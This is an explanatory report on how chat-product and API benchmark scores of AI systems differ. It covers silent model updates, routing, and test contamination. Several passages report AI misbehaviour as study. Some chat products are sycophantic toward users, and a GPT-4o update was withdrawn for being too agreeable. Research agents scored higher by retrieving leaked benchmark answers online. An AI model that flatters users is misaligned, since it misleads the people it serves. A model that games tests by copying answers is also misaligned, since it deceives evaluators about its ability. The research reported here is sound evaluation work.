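Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Wiki Live Challenge*, asked eleven systems to write encyclopedia articles on 100 subjects. Each subject had a recent Wikipedia article that had passed the site's review for "Good Articles". An AI grader compared each system's article with the Wikipedia article on 39 criteria, such as neutral wording and a clear introduction. For six of the systems, including OpenAI's, Perplexity's and xAI's, five people were paid $1 per article to collect the articles from the companies' web services in December 2025.

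Some products first reply with a question, for example about which direction the research should take, and don't start work until the collector answers. The answer becomes part of the prompt, so a collector who gives a helpful one could improve the report without meaning to. Wang, Xu and colleagues therefore had every collector paste in the same reply, telling the product to do all the research itself according to the criteria it already had and to stay away from Wikipedia.

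The fixed reply kept the collectors from helping some products more than others, but it didn't answer the follow-up question. A real user who explained what they wanted might get a better report, so the scores may understate what these products can do in normal use. The reply also repeated the ban on Wikipedia, so products that returned a follow-up question received the ban twice.

The ban did not always work. In Perplexity's reports, 34 percent of the statements cited the Wikipedia article that served as the reference, as did 15 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro's reports. The problem also occurred when the team ran the newer Gemini 3 Pro agent through its API, where the figure was 23 percent. Before measuring how many of Wikipedia's facts each report covered, the researchers removed the statements that cited the article, but they could not remove facts that a product had taken from Wikipedia and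 credited to another site.

Gemini 3 Pro also had the highest writing score, 58 percent, compared with 35 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the web page. Most of that gap probably comes from the newer model, but the access route also changed, from the web page to the API. The API cost $157 for 100 reports, while OpenAI's web product cost $300, including $100 for the collectors.

The other benchmark, TaxoBench, tests whether research agents can find the important papers on a topic and sort them into a tree of subtopics. In *Can Deep Research Agents Find and Organize?*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) used 72 published surveys of computer science research as the standard. They ran seven agents on all 72 topics through the product interfaces in November and December 2025 and measured recall, the share of the experts' chosen papers that an agent found. OpenAI's agent, built on its o3 model, had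 the highest recall, at 21 percent.

The agents did not all receive the same instructions. OpenAI's, xAI's and Perplexity's agents got one version. DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao got another, which allowed only papers on arXiv, an online archive of research papers, so they could not return any paper the experts had chosen that was not on arXiv. These three had the lowest recall, between 3 and 5 percent. The rule probably explains only part of that, since most papers in this field are on arXiv, but it makes the ranking less trustworthy. Because of a mistake in the template, Gemini's prompt described the field of every survey as "LLM alignment", the study of how to make language models behave as intended. Gemini still came second, with 15 percent recall, and might have come closer to OpenAI's agent with a correct prompt.

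On 119 occasions, the agents also retrieved the survey that contained the answers. Qwen accounted for 77 of these, yet it found only 4 percent of the experts' papers, so it apparently did not copy the survey's reference list. Zhang and colleagues published their prompts and scoring code but kept the agents' reports private. Outsiders can repeat the test on today's products but cannot check the grading of the original reports.

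### Typical errors and their direction

Accidental errors in hand-run tests tend to lower the score, because they often make a right answer wrong but almost never correct a wrong one. Pasting a formula into a chat box may remove its formatting, so that 3⁶ becomes 36 and the system solves the wrong problem. A tester may also cut off the end of a reply and lose the answer.

The tester's own decisions more often raise the score. A tester may have good reason to give a system another try, accept an answer in an unexpected form or leave its tools on, but each of these gives the system more chances to succeed.

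| Error or decision | Likely effect on the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong mode selected | Lower if a weaker mode answers, higher if a stronger one does | Epoch AI used screenshots to guard against this |
| Copying faults | Lower | Six Deep Think replies did not copy as valid code |
| Retry after no response | Slightly higher than with one try | Deep Think had up to ten retries |
| Retry after a wrong answer | Higher, sometimes by a lot | Counting both GPT-5 Pro runs would raise 13 percent to 17 |
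| Lenient grading | Higher | Deep Think gained 3 points on Tiers 1–3 and 2 on Tier 4 |
| Tools left on | Higher if solutions are online or code does the work | Grok 4 Heavy found published write-ups |
| Different prompts for different systems | Either way | Three TaxoBench agents could list only arXiv papers |

Lenient grading is especially hard to avoid when the same person copies a reply from the chat page and grades it, because that person knows which system wrote it. MathArena's graders don't know which model produced a solution. A hand-run test can also be graded blind if one person collects the replies, removes the product names and passes them to someone else, who grades them by rules the testers wrote before the run.

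## Does a chat product score the same as the model behind its API?

A chat product usually doesn't score the same as the model behind its API. In the spring 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, chat products scored 3.4 percentage points lower on average than the closest models available through an API. Depending on the product and the test, the chat product scored anywhere from 28 points lower to 3 points higher. Some smaller studies found larger gaps, also in both directions. A hand-run score can therefore differ from an API score even if the tester copies every reply correctly and grades it blind.

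### Nine tests on seven chat products

Wang and colleagues tested two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. Six of their nine tests measure general ability. ARC has school science questions, GSM8K has arithmetic word problems, MMLU has questions from 57 academic subjects, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene. In WinoGrande, it picks which of two words fits a gap in a sentence.

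The other three tests measure behaviour that a product's hidden instructions, filters or tools might change. BBQ checks whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people from different social groups. AA-Omniscience asks for expert-level facts in fields such as law and finance. The last measures sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. It uses 100 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each post has an original version, in which readers sided with the poster, and a rewritten version, in which the poster is at fault. Siding with the poster both times counts as sycophancy, and the score is the share of pairs in which the model avoids it.

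The researchers asked every question five times through the chat product and five times through the API. Their program opened a fresh chat or API request in every session, selected the model and prepared the question. Once all the sessions were ready, it submitted the question to all of them within seconds, so a model update was unlikely to affect only one side of the comparison.

They also turned off memory and chat history, started each run with a clean browser profile, and used the same network and subscription type for all accounts with a given company. They told Gemini not to search the web both through its API and on its chat page. They removed the chat page's formatting and graded the replies from both routes with the same program, which found an answer in 99.9 percent of them. One of the researchers checked 1,280 replies, most of which the program had marked as wrong or unreadable,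 and disagreed with its grading of 17.

The researchers compared three accounts with each company on BBQ. The ChatGPT accounts scored 90.7, 93.8 and 93.9 percent, a spread that could be due to chance. The Claude accounts differed from one another by about a point at most, as did the Gemini accounts. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers asked the BBQ questions in separate chats or one after another in the same chat, but this seems not to have mattered. When they repeated the test with separate chats, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 83.1 percent instead of 84.0, and GPT-5.3 Instant scored 93.7 instead of 93.9.

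### How large the gap was

To estimate the average gap, Wang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the graded replies:

correct = β₀ + β₁ × API + b + c × API + s + q + error

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "API" is 1 for an API reply and 0 for a chat reply. The terms b, s and q allow for harder benchmarks, better systems and harder questions, and c lets the gap between API and chat scores vary by benchmark. The average gap, β₁, was estimated at 3.4 points, with a 95 percent interval of 1.2 to 5.6.

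They also estimated the gap by repeatedly drawing random samples of the questions, which gave 3.2 points and a much narrower interval, 2.8 to 3.6. This interval treats the nine benchmarks as the only ones of interest, while the wider one allows for the gap to differ on other benchmarks. The wider interval is therefore the better guide for a score on a test the study did not include.

Seven systems and nine tests make 63 comparisons. About three of these would look significant at the usual 5 percent level by chance, so the researchers applied a stricter threshold. Of the 42 comparisons that passed it, the API scored higher in 40. The two exceptions were GPT-5.3 Instant on HellaSwag and on BBQ, where the chat page scored 3.0 and 2.5 points higher.

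The chat products were also less consistent, with a test–retest agreement of 94.8 percent, compared with 96.9 percent through the API. This measure is the share of pairs of runs on the same question that agree, averaged over all questions. If four of a question's five runs are right and one is wrong, six of the ten pairs agree, so the agreement for that question is 60 percent.

The size of the difference again depended on the product. Agreement was 5.6 points lower on the chat page for GPT-5.4 Thinking and 3.9 points lower for GPT-5.3 Instant, but only 0.7 to 1.6 points lower for the Claude and Gemini systems.

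### When the ranking changes

The access route sometimes changed which of two systems scored higher. On BBQ, GPT-5.4 Thinking beat GPT-5.3 Instant through the API, 92.8 percent to 91.5, but lost to it on the chat page, 90.8 to 93.9. On WinoGrande, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5 through the API, 92.4 to 87.3, but Haiku led on the chat page, 89.0 to 88.3. Haiku's 0.7-point lead is about one question out of 133, so the two were nearly tied there.

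To compare whole rankings, Wang and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of systems and d is the number of places a system moves between the rankings. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.4 Thinking and Gemini 3 Flash Fast swapped second and third place and the other five systems did not move. The sum of d² is therefore 2, and ρ is 1 − 12 ÷ 336, or 0.96.

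The average over the nine tests was only 0.52. However, the lowest value, 0.07, came from GSM8K, where all seven systems scored between 97.9 and 99.1 percent through the API, a gap of fewer than three questions out of 237. Two sets of API runs would probably also rank such close systems differently, but the researchers did not report by how much. On AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12 to 63 percent, the ranking hardly changed. The access route therefore affects rankings most when systems score close together, and those are the systems that readers of a comparison table most want to separate.

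### What produces the average

The table shows how many points higher each system scored through the API than on its chat page, using simple averages of the published results. A negative number means the chat page scored higher.

| System | Six general tests | Bias (BBQ) | Facts (AA-Omniscience) | Sycophancy | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 3.7 | −2.5 | 1.7 | −3.0 | 2.0 |
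| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 5.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 9.2 | 5.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.9 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 28.4 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 10.8 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | 3.4 | 5.7 | 11.0 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 7.8 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 1.4 | 3.0 | 9.8 | 19.0 | 4.5 |
| **Average** | **2.1** | **2.1** | **3.9** | **11.9** | **3.4** |

The sycophancy test has by far the largest gap. Without it, the average gap would fall from 3.4 to 2.3 points. The test measures how readily a product agrees with its user. A company may well adjust this for its chat page, so the result is weak evidence of how well the product would do in mathematics or science.

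On the six general tests, the two ChatGPT systems scored 3.7 and 5.3 points lower on the chat page than through the API, while the Claude and Gemini systems scored between 0.5 and 2.0 points lower. Claude Opus 4.6 did nearly as well on the chat page as through the API. The average gap of 3.4 points therefore describes few of the individual products well. Because the subscriptions differed between companies, these results don't prove that OpenAI's chat product is generally worse than its rivals at preserving a model's ability.

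A single result also has a large effect. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94.0 percent on WinoGrande through the API and 75.0 percent on the chat page. The published standard error of this 19-point gap is 4.9 points over five runs, so the gap's standard deviation between runs was about 11 points (4.9 × √5), and some runs must have gone far worse than others. This looks more like an intermittent problem, such as some questions going to a weaker model, than a steady effect of the chat page.

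The AA-Omniscience grading program leaves out questions that a system declines to answer. If a chat product guesses where the API model would decline, the wrong guesses lower its score even though the two have the same knowledge.

The choice of questions may also affect the gap. The answer is a letter on five of the six general tests and a number on the other. The shortened tests have a higher proportion of questions that distinguish between models, so the gap could be smaller on the full tests, where more of the questions are easy for every system. The study did not include long tasks or very hard problems, which could produce quite different gaps.

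### Nine places where a difference could arise

Wang and colleagues divide the path from question to answer into nine layers. They could control some, test others only through the API, and do nothing about the rest.

| Layer | What can differ on the chat page | How the study handled it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The page may alter the text before sending it | Sent the same plain text by both routes |
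| Account and routing | The account may belong to a trial group or reach a different variant | Kept subscriptions the same and compared accounts |
| User context | Memory, saved preferences and earlier messages | Switched off memory and preferences |
| Company instructions | Hidden text ahead of the question | Added likely versions of the text to API requests |
| Answer settings | Randomness and reasoning effort | Varied both through the API |
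| Servers | Different machines, queues or stored results | Could not test |
| Model weights | A different version of the trained network | Could not test |
| Tools | Automatic web search or code | Switched them off, or asked Gemini not to search |
| Output | Formatting and filters | Removed the formatting but could not see any filters |

The most serious uncertainty is whether the chat page and the API use the same model weights. If a company uses a smaller or less precise version of the network for its chat page, comparing the scores means comparing two different models. A score from ChatGPT would still show how ChatGPT performs, but it would be wrong to blame the chat page's instructions or filters for a gap caused by the network.

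The researchers rule out tools as an explanation for the gap. That seems right for ChatGPT and Claude, but Gemini may sometimes have searched despite being asked not to.

### Can API settings reproduce the chat page?

Automated tests would be a good substitute for hand-run ones if testers could make the API behave like the chat page. Wang and colleagues first tried to do this by reproducing the chat products' hidden instructions. For five of the seven systems, they placed publicly circulated texts said to be these instructions before the questions. Those texts may be incomplete or out of date.

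Adding hidden instructions to the API lowered its test–retest agreement from 97.2 to 95.4 percent, close to the 94.8 percent measured on the chat pages. Such instructions may be one reason why chat products vary more than the API.

The instructions did not close the gap in accuracy. The researchers report an average gap, ignoring direction, of 6.5 points without the instructions and 6.4 with them. Those averages don't match the 45 individual results they published, which average 3.8 points without the instructions and 4.2 with them.

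That overall result hides large changes on the sycophancy test:

| System | API | API with circulated instructions | Chat page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 67.6 | 56.5 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 84.8 | 73.4 | 75.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 75.9 | 66.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2 | 88.0 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8 | 55.9 | 66.8 |

For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the instructions brought the API score close to the chat page's score. For Gemini, they overshot it by 11 points, and for Claude Opus they moved the API score further from it. Instructions can change this kind of behaviour a lot, so it's plausible that they cause much of the sycophancy gap. But a tester who adds instructions without having the exact text may get a score further from the chat page's than with no instructions.

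The researchers then varied the randomness of the replies for four models on BBQ and HellaSwag. None of the eight experiments showed a significant change in accuracy. Varying the reasoning effort had a significant effect in only one of eight experiments, where GPT-5.4's scores on HellaSwag spanned 2.2 points.

These experiments rule out less than they seem to because they cover only two tests with fairly small gaps, leaving out WinoGrande and the sycophancy test, where the gaps were largest. They also varied the amount of reasoning but never switched it off, and switching it off can affect scores much more. In a separate API comparison, GPT-5.4 without reasoning scored 85.4 percent on WinoGrande and 81.7 percent on HellaSwag, compared with 94.0 and 94.6 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. If ChatGPT skipped the reasoning on some WinoGrande questions because they looked easy, its score would fall.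 This could explain part of the 19-point gap but not all of it, since even without reasoning the API scored 10 points higher than the chat page.

The study uses the same comparison to claim that switching from the API to the chat page can lower performance as much as going back a full model version. GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 without reasoning differed by an average of 4.5 points, ignoring direction, which is similar to the 5.0 points GPT-5.4 Thinking lost on the chat page. But the newer model scored lower than the older one on eight of the nine tests, so going back a version would have raised most of the scores. On WinoGrande, the older model led 94.4 to 85.4 and was practically level with GPT-5.4 Thinking. The comparison therefore gives a sense of the size of the drop but doesn't show that the chat page loses a generation of progress.

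### The same model with the opposite result

A second study, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5.3 Instant on BBQ and got the opposite result. It compared the API with the chat page that people see without logging in, using 198 BBQ questions and 203 from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. It asked each question three times with web search on and three times with it off.

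| Test | Web search | API | Chat page |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Off | 81.9 | 79.1 |
| BBQ | On | 77.8 | 75.9 |
| SafetyBench | Off | 88.5 | 85.9 |
| SafetyBench | On | 80.6 | 84.4 |

Encarnación and colleagues found that, with search off, the chat page scored 2.8 points lower than the API on BBQ, whereas Wang and colleagues found it scored 2.5 points higher. The 2.8-point difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so the two studies may conflict less than they appear to. Encarnación and colleagues took equal numbers of questions from 11 categories of bias, while Wang and colleagues drew theirs at random and used paid accounts.

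Both teams used the same API name for the model, yet one measured 81.9 percent through the API and the other 91.5. This difference of almost 10 points is several times the gap between access routes in either study. The choice of questions probably explains much of it, and the wording of the prompts may explain some. Anyone who compared a chat score from one study with an API score from the other would mistake this difference for an effect of the chat page.

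On SafetyBench, the API scored higher than the chat page without web search. Search lowered the API's score by about 8 points and the chat page's by only 1.5, which put the chat page ahead. A tester who doesn't know whether search was on therefore can't tell which is likely to score higher.

Encarnación and colleagues also checked whether answers differed more between the API and the chat product than between repeated runs of either one. On BBQ without search, answers differed on 8.9 percent of the questions between two API runs, 10.0 percent between two chat runs, and 13.0 percent between an API run and a chat run. The access route mattered, but most of the disagreement would have occurred between two runs through the same route.

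### Health advice and delusions

ChatGPT and the API also differ in their answers to open-ended questions. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, sent 50 patients' questions to each, three times. With GPT-5.3, ChatGPT invited the user to continue the conversation in 98 percent of its replies, compared with 71 percent through the API. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 67 percent in ChatGPT and 99 percent through the API. ChatGPT's replies were easier to read than the API's with GPT-5.3 but harder with GPT-5.4.

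The model version may not be the only cause of the reversal, because the researchers ran GPT-5.4 with web search and extended reasoning but ran GPT-5.3 with neither.

The medical content changed much less. Pu and colleagues listed the medical concepts in each reply, such as possible diagnoses and tests, and measured the overlap between two replies as the share of their combined concepts that appeared in both. For GPT-5.3, the overlap was 65 percent between replies from the same route and 62 percent between ChatGPT and the API. A benchmark that scores friendliness and readability could therefore show a large gap between ChatGPT and the API, while one that scores medical content shows almost none on the same replies.

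*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied longer conversations, in which the tested model replied 20 times to another AI model playing a person drawn to conspiracy theories or showing early signs of mania. For the chat tests, research assistants copied each message into ChatGPT by hand. Two assistants then marked harmful behaviour in each reply, such as treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as suggesting outside help. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3, and the researchers averaged the totals per reply.

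| Model | Harmful, API | Harmful, ChatGPT | Helpful, API | Helpful, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.70 | 7.40 | 0.29 | 2.39 |
| GPT-5 | 1.95 | 2.26 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in ChatGPT. The GPT-4o result is fairly solid, with a gap in harmful behaviour of 5.3 points and a standard error of about 2.0 if the two sets of 14 conversations are treated as independent. GPT-5's gap in harmful behaviour is 0.3 points with a standard error of about 0.8, so it could easily be zero. Its gap in helpful behaviour is larger, at 1.8 points with a standard error of about 1.0, but still uncertain. The study therefore gives good evidence that the size of the gap depends on the model, but weaker evidence that the direction does.

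OpenAI presented the API versions as matching the models in ChatGPT. But it had also announced that ChatGPT might pass sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the API did the same. Some of the better "GPT-4o" replies in ChatGPT may therefore have come from another model. That would fit the study's largest relative difference, with GPT-4o suggesting outside help about 40 times as much in ChatGPT as through the API.

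The researchers reached the API through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, and this may have contributed too. In a different study, Scarso and colleagues stopped using OpenRouter because its results differed by up to 10 points on a 100-point scale from those they got directly from the companies.

### Gaps above 20 points in both directions

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) reports some of the largest gaps. The researchers asked models to rate the scientific reliability of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement stretched accepted ideas about why animals help their relatives into unsupported claims about ethnic groups and migration, so a good rating would be low. The researchers ran the API tests with a script and the web tests by hand on free accounts.

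| Model and date | API | Web interface | API minus web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, October–November 2025 | 63.3 | 35.9 | 27.4 |
| GPT-4.1, November 2025 | 34.7 | 12.6 | 22.1 |
| Grok 4, November 2025 | 24.8 | 71.0 | −46.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, February 2026 | 15.0 | 35.7 | −20.7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, February 2026 | 75.0 | 5.5 | 69.5 |
| GPT-5.2, February 2026 | 20.0 | 20.6 | −0.6 |

The models rated the statement lower through the web interface than through the API in some cases and higher in others. Through both, they gave a correct statement about natural selection an average rating between 95 and 100 and a long-refuted one about inheritance an average between 0 and 5, so the difference was not simply due to the models misunderstanding the task.

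The largest gap, for Grok 4.1 Fast, is also the least reliable. The model answered 0 in 13 of 15 web runs and 40 and 42 in the other two, adding a 0 after the 40. Scarso and colleagues think the zeros reflect a malfunction rather than a judgement. That seems right, because the slower Grok modes gave moderate scores with reasons. Three months earlier, the same model had scored about 75 through the API and 72 on the web.

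Claude Opus 4.1 refused all 15 times to rate the statement on the web, explaining that a number would lend the claim scientific credibility, but it answered 25 every time through the API. An average can't express this gap because the web runs produced no ratings.

All of these results depend on one contested statement, so they don't show the typical gap on general benchmarks. The API runs also used the lowest level of randomness, while the web pages used whatever level the companies had chosen. This may explain part of the Gemini 3 Pro gap, because its web ratings ranged from 15 to 60 while its API rating was 15 every time. Testers also have little proof of which model version answered on a free web page. But uncertainty about settings and model version affects any hand-run score on a free account, so the study is a fair warning about how far such a score can differ from an API score.

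### No fixed correction

Adding 3.4 points to every chat score barely improves it as an estimate of the API score, even on the data that the 3.4 points came from. Across the 63 comparisons by Wang and colleagues, the unadjusted chat score has an average error of 3.7 points. Adding 3.4 points reduces the error only to 3.4 and makes the estimate worse in 28 of them. Claude Opus 4.6 would get an impossible 102 percent on ARC, and Claude Haiku 4.5 would still be 25 points too low on the sycophancy test.

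A separate correction for each product and test would fit these results better, but calculating it would require the API score that the tester lacks, and a system without an API has no such score. The correction would also soon be out of date, because companies keep changing both the models and the products.

The most direct solution is to run the same questions through both the chat product and the API whenever a system has both. Epoch AI did this for GPT-5 Pro, but with too few problems to detect a gap of a few points. If only a chat score exists, it is best read as a measurement of the chat product. On general tests like those in the spring 2026 study, the access route alone could account for a chat product's lead of two or three points over a system tested through the API, or a lead of five points for ChatGPT.

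## Can a hand-run result be obtained again later?

A hand-run result can usually be obtained again only for a short time, because testers can't choose which version of a web product they use. How much this matters depends on why someone wants to test the product again.

Another tester may want to repeat the run with the same questions, version and settings to check whether the first score was a mistake or a fluke. They may want to re-measure the same system with different prompts, accounts or graders to see whether the score depended on the first tester's choices. Or they may want to test the system's successor to see whether a conclusion such as "the chat page does worse than the API" still holds.

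With a web product, the first two are possible only until the company changes something, and the tester may not find out when that happens. Testing a successor is nearly always possible, but a different result doesn't show that the original was wrong. For example, Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved worse through the API than in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 showed a smaller difference in the opposite direction, and both findings may be correct.

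### Changes under the same name

The best-known early evidence of such changes comes from two versions of GPT-4, dated March and June 2023, that OpenAI offered through its API. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked both versions whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Accuracy fell from 84.0 percent for the March version to 51.1 percent for the June version. Over the same period, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6 to 76.2 percent.

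GPT-4's lower score in June may overstate how much worse it had become at mathematics. The June version called almost all the numbers composite, which was enough to score about 50 percent because half of them were prime. It had also stopped following the instruction to work step by step, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. Without that instruction, the earlier version scored 59.6 percent and the June version 51.0 percent, a much smaller gap.

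Chance is unlikely to explain changes this large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when Chen and colleagues repeated questions to the same version, its answers differed in only 2.8 and 7.0 percent of cases. Because both versions had dates, the researchers could also run them side by side, which a ChatGPT user could not do.

Some changes to ChatGPT appear only in its release notes, sometimes weeks later. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the thinking time of two settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking and accidentally shortened that of a third, "Extended". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company restored "Extended" on 4 February. For those 25 days, a tester who chose it got less reasoning than the same setting had given before. OpenAI doesn't report how much this affected the quality of the answers.

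Other versions disappear within days. OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and withdrew the update four days later because the model had become too agreeable. Anyone who tested ChatGPT for sycophancy in those four days measured a version that later testers could not use.

A product can also get worse when nobody has changed the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes a decline in Claude's answers in August and early September 2025 to three faults in the company's infrastructure. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose poorer wording too often.

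According to Anthropic's status page, quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), one fault affected a small share of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September and became more common from 29 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, misrouting affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. If accuracy on those requests had been 20 points lower than usual, a benchmark run in that hour would have scored about 3 points lower (0.16 × 20).

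Anthropic says it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but an accidental fault spoils a measurement just as much as a deliberate cut. The company had trouble telling the first complaints from ordinary variation in feedback, so a tester with 50 questions would have had little chance of noticing the problem.

Companies rarely give outside testers enough information to identify which version they tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined seven companies that offer both an API and a chatbot. None disclosed which dated version its chatbot used, and only Mistral included chatbot updates in its developer changelog. Testers can still use OpenAI's separate notes for ChatGPT to check whether a known change happened during a run.

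### Automatic routing

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave ChatGPT a router that switches automatically between faster and more thorough models. The score then depends on the router as well as on the models. Suppose one model gets 90 percent of a test right, another gets 70 percent, and the router sends 70 percent of the questions to the better one. The expected score is 84 percent. If the company changes the split to half and half, the expected score falls to 80 percent, although neither model has changed.

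After complaints about the router, OpenAI added manual "Fast" and "Thinking" modes beside "Auto". But users who chose a mode didn't always get the same model. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that ChatGPT switched from GPT-5 Thinking to a smaller version after 3,000 messages in a week. In March 2026 OpenAI made GPT-5.4 mini the fallback for paying users who reached their limit with GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5.4 mini didn't appear in the menu, so a screenshot of it would not have shown the switch.

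The subject of a question can also affect which model answers it. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI began sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant instead of a reasoning model when the user had chosen "Auto" or a non-reasoning model. A tester who repeated a mental health test after that date with the same menu choice could have got answers from a different model.

The menu has since become less specific. In the version OpenAI describes for the GPT-6 period, users choose "Instant", "Medium", "High", "Extra High" or "Pro", and the available models depend on their plan. On the Free and Go plans, "Instant" uses GPT-5.6 Luna. Readers can't tell which model produced a score labelled only "ChatGPT, Instant".

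Testers can sometimes recover part of this information. The Decoder reported that, from August 2025, ChatGPT showed which model had produced a reply when the user hovered over the "Regenerate" button. A tester who recorded that name for every reply could detect a switch to a smaller model, but not an update that left the name unchanged.

### Retired models and products

On 13 February 2026 OpenAI removed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from ChatGPT but made no changes to the API at that time. Some comparisons between chat pages and APIs could then no longer be repeated. Scarso and colleagues had found a 22-point gap between the two for GPT-4.1 in November 2025, but three months later only the API half could be rerun. The GPT-4o conversations that research assistants had copied into ChatGPT for Kirgis and colleagues could no longer be rerun there either.

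A tester can't return to a retired model by reopening an old chat. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically with GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4. A follow-up question in a saved GPT-5.1 chat would have been answered by one of those models, with its answer appearing below GPT-5.1's earlier responses.

OpenAI gives notice of some retirements. In May 2026 it announced that GPT-4.5 would leave ChatGPT in 30 days and o3 in 90 days, which gave testers time for a last run. Whole types of product can disappear too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* record that in October 2026 the company stopped affected business customers from creating custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users set up for a particular purpose) and began moving existing ones to a replacement.

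### Tests that depend on the live web

A deep research agent's result can change even if the company doesn't change the product, because the agent searches the web, which keeps changing. If someone posts the benchmark's questions and answers online after the first run, the agent can copy answers it previously had to work out, a problem researchers call search-time contamination.

In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens on six medical benchmarks. They mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an openly available agent that records its searches and the pages it opens. They looked for three kinds of leak: links to benchmark material, pages containing the question, and pages containing both the question and its answer. They found the links by matching web addresses and the questions by comparing text, and used another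 AI model to identify leaked answers. On a sample that people also checked, this method found 83 percent of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found online | Score without search | Score with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24% | 72.5 | 87.3 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 8% | 92.0 | 94.9 |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3% | 73.2 | 76.2 |
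| MedQA | 1,273 | 3% | 89.0 | 91.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, biology and chemistry | 149 | 2% | 15.4 | 24.8 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 1% | 28.5 | 40.6 |

Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that contamination inflated scores by up to 4 percent. The figure apparently comes from Humanity's Last Exam, where the agent scored 24.8 percent overall but 20.8 percent on questions for which its searches returned no links to benchmark material. That difference probably overstates the effect, because the researchers found leaked answers for only 3 of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points. On MedMCQA, the agent scored higher on questions without such links (90.2 percent, compared with 87.3 percent overall), so the questions with and without links probably differ in difficulty.

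Leaked answers clearly helped when the agent found them. On MedMCQA, it correctly answered about 95 percent of the questions for which it found leaked answers. Leaving those questions out lowers its score from about 87 to 85 percent. Search also improved the MedXpertQA score by 12 points, but the researchers found leaked answers for only 1 percent of the questions, so most of that improvement probably came from ordinary research.

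The problem also affects commercial products. Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 97 percent without search and 99 percent with it, so the leaks could raise its score only slightly. On a harder test, the same rate of leakage could raise the score much more.

The result of a repeat run depends on how many answers have appeared online since the first run. If a benchmark has 100 questions and answers to 5 that an agent missed are later posted, its score could rise by up to 5 points without any improvement in the product. The score could also fall if useful pages disappear.

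One remedy is to replace the live web with a fixed collection of documents. *DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) provides one for each of 100 research tasks, mixing useful pages with misleading and irrelevant ones. The largest collections contain an average of 465.5 pages. Researchers can run different models on the same documents months apart, but they have to use an agent that searches the collection. A tester normally can't make a commercial web product do that, so the repeatable test leaves out the product's own search.

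### Questions that leak through the chat page

Running a test by hand can also expose its questions to the company that makes the model. If the company trains its next model on questions typed into the chat page, that model may do better on the same test without being more capable in general. This mainly affects tests of a successor, because a model that stays fixed gets no further training.

Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, reviewed research on ChatGPT from its first year. They found 255 papers and judged 212 relevant, 90 of which had used the web interface. At the time, OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on individual users' chats but not on API data. By the reviewers' count, the 90 papers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets to OpenAI, including more than 95 percent of the samples in over half of the datasets.

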